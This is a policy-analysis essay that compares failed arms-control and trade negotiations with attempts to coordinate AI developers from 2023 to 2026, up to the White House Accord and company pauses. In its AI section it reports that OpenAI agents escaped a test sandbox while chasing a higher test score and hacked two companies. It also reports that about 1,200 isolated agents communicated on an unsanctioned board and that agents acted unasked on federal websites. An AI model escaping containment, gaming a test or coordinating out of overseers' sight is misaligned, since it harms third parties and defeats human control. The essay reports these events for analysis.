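The objection has some merit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1993 after more than twenty years of talks, provides for inspections. Inspections for biology were always going to be harder to agree on, because someone can grow a dangerous microbe in a small laboratory with ordinary equipment, and a vaccine maker has good reasons to own the same microbes and equipment.

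Members finally agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, in a working group with seven topics and 60 days of meetings over four years. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists many events that had changed how governments thought about the convention since 2001, including Covid, cheaper biotechnology and the use of chemical weapons in Syria. In 2022 Russia also accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity, which the UN Security Council rejected.

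The old failure still divides the members. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, a few states blame the convention's weaknesses mainly or entirely on the American decision of July 2001. China, Iran and Russia are the leading advocates of a single, legally binding treaty, much like the one members were negotiating then. China wants to begin by reviewing the text from the 1990s. Russia has brought back its old proposals, including limits on quantities, which most Western countries reject because the convention bans certain purposes rather than amounts. The United States, Britain and the European Union prefer smaller steps, some of them binding, and oppose relying on a single treaty.

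This case comes closest, of all the treaty cases, to a failure that made later agreement harder. The nearly finished text gave one side a grievance and a standard for rejecting anything weaker. How much this matters depends on whether those governments would accept a smaller agreement if the protocol had never existed. Iran's main complaint is about sanctions, which are unrelated to the failure in 2001, and Russia might well have found another reason to object. The United States has also changed its position since then. In November 2024, it and six other countries proposed an organisation to implement the convention, in a paper that Littlewood and Lentzos call more concrete than anything in over two decades.

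In 2025 the working group moved from general debate to drafting, but procedural deadlocks at the end of the year prevented it from adopting a substantive report, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. It was due to start its last five days of talks on 7 December 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded that by the end of August, members had agreed on about 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally. But no part is final until members accept the whole. On the first day of the August session, some governments objected in public to passages that negotiators had settled in private.

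Even if the talks in December succeed completely, they would not produce an inspection system. The draft would create one body to follow developments in science and another to help countries use biology peacefully. It would leave verification to a further working group. A conference in 2027 would then have to approve the plans.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, said that it had ended "a 21-year-old deadlock". He warned in August that if the new talks failed, the process risked "imploding" and would fall back to where it was in 2021, because members would not repeat the work. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, also doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks, and had heard delegates wonder about moving to a different forum. Both are close to the negotiations and predict that one failure would damage the next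 attempt. But Bencini was also urging delegates to compromise, so he had a reason to make failure sound as bad as possible.

### Autonomous weapons

In 2013, member governments of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In December 2021, a conference of its members failed to open negotiations on binding rules. In *Killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021), Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible, and counted 40 countries in favour of new international law.

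The conference gave an expert group ten more days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Experts didn't regard this as a mandate to work on a binding agreement, according to *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022). An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct got little support.

Campaigners responded by looking for ways to negotiate a treaty outside this forum. Human Rights Watch pointed out that countries had banned landmines and cluster munitions that way. In May 1996, members of the forum could agree only on restrictions on landmines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a complete ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. If those three also refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the countries most able to build such weapons.

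Brazil, Chile and Mexico said at the end of the 2021 conference that they were willing to pursue the issue elsewhere. The UN General Assembly has since adopted several resolutions on the subject, which need only a majority vote. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* attributes this search for alternatives to the convention's failure to deliver results. In this case, failure seems to have helped by showing supporters that they needed a forum without vetoes and by giving them a threat to use against the states blocking progress.

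The expert group finished another three years of work in September 2026. Burkhalter (2026) reported in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that the group's members had agreed on a definition of the weapons and some basic principles. On 21 November, after 13 years of talks and five years after the 2021 failure, a new conference decided to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

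The 2021 mandate already used the word "elaborate", so the real advance is the change from "possible measures" to an "instrument". Governments have still not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one (ICRC, 2026). Campaigners called the result watered down.

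Support for binding rules on autonomous weapons evidently didn't collapse after 2021. Halfway through the 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted more than twice as many supporters as the 40 in 2021, though the newer count includes countries that are merely open to the idea. Article 36, which campaigns on weapons law, had predicted in *CCW Review Conference will provide a foundation for negotiations regardless of outcome* that supporters could use even a failed conference to build a common position. It also warned them that blaming each other would make later partnerships harder.

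Military practice has moved in the other direction. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that rely on AI for surveillance, targeting and attack. This has made the subject more urgent, but it has also given armies more to lose from a ban. The war would have had both effects even if the 2021 conference had never met. Russia and the United States were reluctant to accept binding rules before the conference and still were five years later, so the conference's failure explains little of their reluctance.

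### The test ban vote and the trade organisation

In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which extends the 1963 ban to underground tests. The treaty needed 67 votes and received 48. Twenty-seven years later, the United States had still not ratified it, and it cannot enter into force without US ratification.

The vote did make later politicians cautious. In 2009 President Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never asked the Senate to vote. His officials said that they wanted to inform senators first and would not rush the treaty as the Senate had in 1999. But the simplest explanation for the failure to ratify is that the treaty has always had enough opponents in the Senate to block it. Supporters were 19 votes short of the required 67 in 1999 and have probably been short ever since.

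Much of what the treaty was meant to achieve happened anyway. The United States kept to a voluntary halt in testing for the next quarter of a century, and the treaty's organisation built a worldwide network of stations that detects underground explosions. A future agreement could rely on that network.

A 2001 news report, which Islamweb reposted as *US Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Accord*, linked the American rejection of the biological weapons protocol to the Senate's vote on the test ban and to the earlier refusal to join the landmine treaty. Heckman's selection problem applies here too. A government that dislikes binding arms treaties will reject several of them in a row, so the sequence alone doesn't show that each refusal made the next one easier.

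The failure of the International Trade Organization did much less harm. In March 1948, 53 countries signed a charter for a body that would oversee tariffs, employment policy, commodity prices and business cartels. The US Congress never approved it, and President Truman's administration stopped seeking its approval in December 1950. By then 23 countries had put a narrower deal into effect, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT. They had meant it to be temporary, but it lasted 47 years, and over that period rich countries cut their average tariffs on industrial goods from perhaps 20% or more to around 5%.

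Governments created the World Trade Organization in 1995. It left out most of the 1948 plans for employment and cartels, but it covered services and patents and had a much stronger system for settling disputes. John Jackson, a legal scholar whose 1990 proposal helped bring it about, traced many of GATT's defects to the failure of the original organisation. That failure delayed a full trade organisation by 45 years but hardly delayed progress on tariffs, mostly because GATT was already working as a fallback.

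### Do crises reopen talks?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may need a crisis before they agree on AI. Of these cases, the 1963 treaty fits that argument best. Both leaders had been badly frightened, and they already had a draft treaty that didn't require either side to accept inspectors. Climate and trade negotiations recovered without a comparable shock.

The biological weapons talks show that a crisis does not always revive failed negotiations. In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the United States rejected the protocol, somebody posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Even after this biological attack, the American delegation proposed in December that the negotiating group's mandate be ended, and the conference broke off for a year. The Bush administration believed that inspecting governments' declared laboratories would not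 stop a terrorist, so the attack strengthened its preference for other measures. Covid may have helped to bring verification back two decades later, but only as a subject for discussion.

After a crisis, people tend to call for the remedy they already favoured. A crisis helps an agreement most when both sides can see the same remedy. They could in 1963, partly because their negotiators had spent years failing to agree on a larger one.

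### Comparing the cases

| Failed attempt | Years until a later agreement | Change in scope | What reopened the matter | How people cited the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 17, to the partial test ban | From international ownership to a ban on some tests | Cuban crisis, fear of fallout | As a source of lessons |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | 6 | From negotiated targets to national pledges | A new deadline, cheaper solar power, a US–China announcement | As a guide to running the next conference |
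| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | 21 to new talks, no agreement after 25 | From inspections to advisory bodies and more talks | Covid, new biotechnology, Russian accusations | As a grievance, and as a warning |
| Autonomous weapons conference, 2021 | 5 to a decision to draft, no agreement yet | Legal force undecided | War in Ukraine, pressure from other forums | As a reason to try elsewhere |
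| US vote on the full test ban, 1999 | None after 27 | Same treaty | Obama's 2009 promise, without a vote | As a reason not to rush |
| International Trade Organization, 1950 | 45, with GATT already in force | Narrower at first, then wider in some areas | Growing trade in services, GATT's weaknesses | As the origin of GATT's defects |

People remembered all of these failures, but they mostly used the memory to change the design, forum or timing of the next attempt. The failure itself became a lasting dispute between the parties only in the biological weapons talks, where one government rejected a text the others had spent six years writing and then refused to keep talking. A public walkout like that may do more damage than a failed conference for which many countries share the blame, but one example isn't enough to establish this.

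Three of the six failures led to a binding agreement on at least part of the same problem. If these were a random sample, the true rate of recovery could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. They aren't random, and even an exact rate wouldn't show whether failure makes later agreement harder, because we would also need to know how often governments agree on equally hard problems without a prior failure. The cases rule out the idea that failure usually makes agreement impossible. They also suggest what recovery requires, since in both 1963 and 2015 negotiators removed the one element that a necessary party would not accept.

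The harm from delay varied far more than the length of the delay. Trade negotiators could still add most of what they had lost after 45 years. Supporters of the Baruch Plan had only about three years before a second country had the bomb, and no later agreement could restore what had been possible in 1946.

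## Attempts to coordinate AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Attempts to coordinate AI developers since the 2023 pause letter have not, on the whole, won less support or asked for less each time. This is some evidence against the idea that failure makes later coordination harder. In September 2026, the heads of rival developers publicly agreed within a single day that AI progress needs to slow down. But by then OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the alarm this caused could have raised support enough to hide a lot of damage from earlier failures.

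The prediction is also hard to test. Proposers may ask for less because they are discouraged or because they have learned what the other side will accept, and smaller requests win support more easily.

Some kinds of support for a slowdown also commit a company more than others. An executive who praises a slowdown on social media gives up almost nothing. A company that delays a training run loses time and money, but it can end the delay whenever it likes. Only a legal limit still applies after the company changes its mind. Between 2023 and 2026, public praise for a slowdown was common, but there were only a handful of delays and very few legal limits.

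### From the pause letter to SB 53

The March 2023 letter called for an immediate six-month pause, and for a government moratorium if companies refused, but neither happened. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, didn't sign. Elon Musk did, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

That same July, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the next year. None of the commitments limited how fast a company could develop AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, and the average was a little over 50%.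 For protecting model weights, it was 17%. Some companies may protect their weights well without disclosing it, but rivals can't check this and so can't rely on the commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Four more signed later. The companies were supposed to publish safety frameworks setting out these levels by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks that spring, though xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. Google said it was meeting them.

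The Paris summit was a clear step down. About sixty countries signed a general statement on AI, but the United States and Britain refused, and J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told the delegates that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The change of American government three weeks before explains this better than a loss of momentum after earlier disappointments, because Trump would have seen AI as a race whatever had happened in Seoul. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he had ordered officials in January to terminate the previous administration's measures on advanced AI, and his July action plan described AI as a race for "global dominance".

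California provides the only case in which the same sponsor failed and tried again. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it omits the auditor and shutdown requirements. Wiener's smaller request is consistent with the claim that failed coordination makes later coordination harder, but his second bill became law.

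### Before and after the Hugging Face attack

The Trump administration had begun to change its position before the summer of 2026. Axios reported that on 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades in widely used software. On 2 June Trump signed an order bringing back government testing of powerful models before release. A draft from May had given the government 90 days to examine a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order gave it 30, after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI. Lobbying cut the review period by two-thirds in under two weeks, and no earlier failure contributed to the cut.

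Participation remained voluntary. In early August, the White House went through the resulting framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, four months after it had dropped its own promise to pause. It also disclosed then that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In an essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described political institutions as very slow to act. He wanted Trump's order to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) correctly predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

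On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. METR's investigation found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei was alarmed because a more capable swarm with the same faults could do far worse. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, and he urged every developer to act as if the attack had happened to it.

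OpenAI paused training. Altman told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials. He and Anthropic both talked about slowing down together, but neither offered at this stage to slow down alone for long.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, whereas most of the leading signatories of the 2023 letter had come from outside these companies. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. But the employees asked the US government only to support work on the tools for pacing, and didn't ask anyone to use them. Far more insiders backed this much smaller request than had backed the 2023 letter, which could be because the organisers had learned from 2023 or because AI had simply become more frightening.

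### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, Amodei published a three-step plan that expanded the requests again. First, developers would let in embedded evaluators. Those in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with China.

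Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's essay appeared. Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Hassabis wrote at seven in the evening that the direction was correct, though "the details need working through". Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all declined to sign the 2023 letter. If its failure had convinced them that slowing down together was hopeless, they had changed their minds by 2026.

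However, they had mostly agreed on a word rather than on specific commitments. Amodei's plan did not specify how slow development should be, and Hassabis and Musk promised nothing definite. Altman went furthest. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too and needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he also accepted that the shift would have a downside.

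Amodei also wrote that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects will pull ahead. He thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that common testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. For the speed limit, he cited the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

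Late that night Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a reasonable test, and OpenAI partly met it within two weeks. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. In one case they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and reposted it elsewhere without being asked. Hours later OpenAI stopped training its latest models, for the second time in three months, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. But OpenAI was responding to its own accidents, so we can't tell whether the agreement of 12 September made any difference.

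### A hotline with China

Xi Jinping visited Washington that same week. Afterwards the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

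American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but announced no second meeting. This was another disappointing attempt followed by a somewhat better one, though a hotline doesn't limit anyone's conduct. It could reduce the danger that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, and it would give negotiators a starting point if they ever wanted to verify a limit. Trump made it plain that he didn't want a limit at present, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

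### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control they agreed to:

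1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

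The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and it has no legal force.

The White House commitments of July 2023 are a good comparison for the Accord because they were the same kind of promise to the same office. Seven companies initially signed the 2023 commitments, and six signed the Accord in 2026. Only xAI was new, since Nvidia had joined the earlier commitments in September 2023. The Accord adds board oversight and has auditors check a company's controls as well as its models. Neither agreement covers the speed of development. After three years of patchy compliance, Washington obtained a slightly stronger promise from about as many companies. The Accord's existence shows that the earlier shortfall had not made companies or officials give up on voluntary pledges, or persuaded them that such pledges weren't enough.

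### A step towards law, or a substitute for it?

The signatories had different ideas of what they had signed. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The text allows both readings, since it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the text legal force.

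A voluntary promise has become law before. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and two years later SB 53 required frameworks much like it. The lack of a federal law two months after the Accord is therefore weak evidence that none will follow. Auditors outside each company and board committees inside it also have an interest in keeping the system going.

However, a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to an industry that has promised to behave. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, but he had ruled out "putting on brakes" three days before the signing, so the Accord can't have caused his reluctance. The Accord would count as a precedent against binding rules if officials cited it as the reason for rejecting a bill. When Sacks attacked Amodei's proposals for legislation two months later, the objection reporters quoted was about the cost to small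 companies, not that the Accord had made a law unnecessary.

The Accord therefore looks like a substitute for a law under this president, who probably wouldn't have signed one anyway, and it could become the first draft of a law under the next. Its larger effect may be on what that law contains. If Congress started from the Accord, it would write rules about audits and committees, and a company can pass every audit no matter how fast it trains its models.

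The companies also lost some of Washington's trust soon after signing. Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Amodei did not mention the incidents at the September gathering with Trump, and Anthropic told officials about them on 8 October. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. It then proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, which it had generally opposed. One of its senior policy staff retracted parts of the bill soon afterwards. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

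This is the best evidence in the record for Carl Shulman's worry about political capital, because Moreno and others were tired of the warnings themselves. A fourth or fifth warning from the same people seems to annoy some of the officials they need. But most of the damage came from late disclosure and a muddled bill, which would have hurt Anthropic's standing even if every earlier attempt at coordination had succeeded.

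### November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leading developers again made public statements within hours of each other. Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and government power to block the training or release of dangerous models. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one.

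In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't said where the threshold should be or how a company would pass. Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

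These requests go further than those of July, and in one respect further than the 2023 letter. The letter asked for a six-month pause, whereas a legal power to block training runs would be permanent. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further still, and had been pushing since early September to make the most advanced AI illegal. If the failures of 2023 to 2025 reduced people's ambitions, the effect did not last.

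Anthropic also acted on its own. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others there, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that it had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Amodei, no particular incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of a willingness to slow down than OpenAI's two stops.

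Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay a substantial sacrifice because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On those figures, the delay takes up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, which by his own argument is all the time American developers have to slow down.

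The delay looks smaller beside Anthropic's speed. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, Anthropic would advance at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year and make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as it did in a year at the old pace (2 × 46/52). Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, since the shares rose almost 16% that day.

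Anthropic will also try out a waiting period before using a new model for research on its successors. The wait will be 14 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That is 16% to 23% of the wait Amodei wants Congress to require of all developers. We would expect this gap from a company in an assurance game, which will accept a short delay to show good faith but will accept the full delay only if its rivals have to as well.

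OpenAI had stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Two leading developers had thus each delayed something, on different schedules and without any agreement between them. A company loses less ground by delaying when its closest rival is delaying too. But neither company had made a commitment that the other could enforce.

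Anthropic and OpenAI acted together on one narrow subject. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that they had restricted access to their models' discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause such research, but they didn't announce a pause.

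### Objections to the companies' proposals

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement". Washington had responded to an alarming run of accidents by letting the industry regulate itself.

Dave Karpf thinks this outcome was inevitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He is especially critical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors, he argues, have power because the government places them in banks and can impose enormous fines. An evaluator who is a guest in Anthropic's offices, doing the same work as its staff for perhaps a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's backers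 funded higher pay, the evaluator would not be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf is right about the incentives, and they matter a great deal for conditional commitments, which depend on verification. He is less fair in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and in his November essay he asked for a law.

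Sacks makes nearly the opposite complaint. He calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies write to keep out small ones. He argues that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, so a giant with a single family of models can absorb them while firms that build many small custom models can't. A $10 million audit would be negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million. This is a good argument for exempting small models, though VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too, particularly those anybody can download and alter.

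The objection that a company wants to use regulation against its smaller competitors applies much less to the speed limit. A company has to wait 60 to 90 days only if it has a much more powerful model to use, so the rule delays the leaders more than anyone else.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei's positions on state law and on keeping companies liable for the harm they cause. But he thinks that a company racing to build superintelligence to set a good example makes everyone else race too, and that the example isn't nearly good enough.

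### Who cited the earlier failures?

Hardly anyone in this record gave past failures as a reason not to try again, which suggests that those failures did not make later coordination much harder.

| Attempt | Support in words | Voluntary acts | Binding limits | Use of earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Thousands, mostly outside the leading developers | None | None | None |
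| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Partial compliance | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 12 published frameworks | None | None |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or Britain | None new | None | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | California's legislature and governor | Not applicable | Publication and reporting duties | The veto of SB 1047, to redesign the bill |
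| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees | None | None | None |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | Heads of rival developers | Evaluators at Anthropic, and promised at OpenAI | None | The 2023 letter, as having come too early |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies and the president | Audits and board oversight promised | None | None |
| Amodei's proposals, November 2026 | Related calls from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | None | A 2025 attempt to override state laws, as a mistake to avoid |

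Amodei mentioned the 2023 letter only to explain why his own proposal was different. Sacks came closest to arguing from the past when he wrote of "just another bid" for regulatory capture, which treats the earlier appeals as evidence of bad faith. VandeHei and Allen noticed the same repetition but concluded that, after so many warnings, people should perhaps believe the companies.

Still, people's silence is weak evidence that they weren't discouraged. Those discouraged by the 2023 letter would be more likely to stop taking part than to publish an essay about it, and we only hear from people who are still trying. An official who privately expects every AI agreement to fail also has no reason to say so.

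### One sequence and one large shock

If 20 of the 100 people who matter most to an agreement had supported a slowdown in the spring of 2026, and 60 had by September, the increase would not show whether earlier failures had reduced support. The failures might have done no harm, and the summer's incidents might have added 40 supporters. Alternatively, 50 people might have supported a slowdown in the spring if nobody had ever tried and failed, and the same incidents would have raised that number to 90. Both explanations fit the figures, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the failures.

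The months before July help only a little in judging the effect of the Hugging Face attack. Trump's testing order and Anthropic's call for a way to pause both came before the attack, so it can't have caused them. But they came after the disclosure about Claude Mythos, which was also a shock. Other things were changing too. Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the start of the summer. Congress was weeks away from midterm elections, and polls showed that most Americans thought AI was bad for society.

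The calmer years before 2026 would be a better test of the claim that failed coordination makes later coordination harder, and they support it slightly more than 2026 does. Companies promised more in 2024 than in 2023, but the Paris summit was a disappointment, and a year later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A new US president and fiercer competition would also explain both setbacks. The record as a whole does rule out an effect so strong that no shock could overcome it.

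The earlier failures to coordinate may also have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. If developers had slowed down in 2023 or 2024, OpenAI might not have had agents capable of the attack by July 2026, or it might have had better ways to contain them. If so, the accident that made coordination easier was partly a result of those failures, and any assessment that treats the new support as a benefit of them must also include the harm from the accident.

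## Investment, competitors, lobbying and antitrust law

Anyone negotiating a slowdown in December 2026 faced far more investment, closer rivals and better-funded opponents than they would have in March 2023. Some of these obstacles may have grown because earlier attempts failed, while others grew for unrelated reasons.

### Investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, and about the same in 2023, when companies ignored the pause letter. They spent roughly $230 billion in 2024 and $400 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend well over $600 billion that year. Most of the increase went into data centres for AI. Customers' demand for AI and the hope of large profits explain this growth much better than the letter's failure does. Companies would have held back investment in early 2023 only if they had expected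 the letter to work, and hardly anyone did.

Companies used to pay for most of this investment out of profits, but they have increasingly borrowed. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with an investment firm. Meta leases the site and has promised to compensate the investors if it leaves early and the site has lost value. OpenAI has much less income. Altman said in November 2025 that it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, when its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year.

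Debt reduces a company's freedom to slow down because the payments fall due whether or not it has a new model to sell. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, spends $10 billion on staff and electricity, and owes $5 billion in interest and rent. If a delay costs it a third of its revenue, it has $5 billion left. If it owes $15 billion instead, the same delay leaves it $5 billion short.

That example probably exaggerates the cost of delaying a training run. A developer that stops training can use the chips to run its existing models for customers or to do safety research. Debt is a stronger reason not to delay a release than not to delay training, since customers may move to a rival with a better model.

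Share offerings add another pressure. ABC News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Shareholders who bought in the hope of fast growth can sell, or try to replace the directors. But they don't always object to a delay, as the rise in Anthropic's shares in November showed. A listed company also risks prosecution if it misleads investors, so its rivals would have some reason to believe an announcement that it had stopped a training run.

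A successful pause in 2023 might well have kept investment lower, and in that sense coordination is harder after a failure than after a success. But these figures are not evidence that companies invested more because an attempt at a pause had failed.

### Competitors

There are still few companies at the frontier, roughly five in June according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Their lead over the next group has changed more than their number. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about safety. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), he testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that this lead had shrunk to between four and six months.

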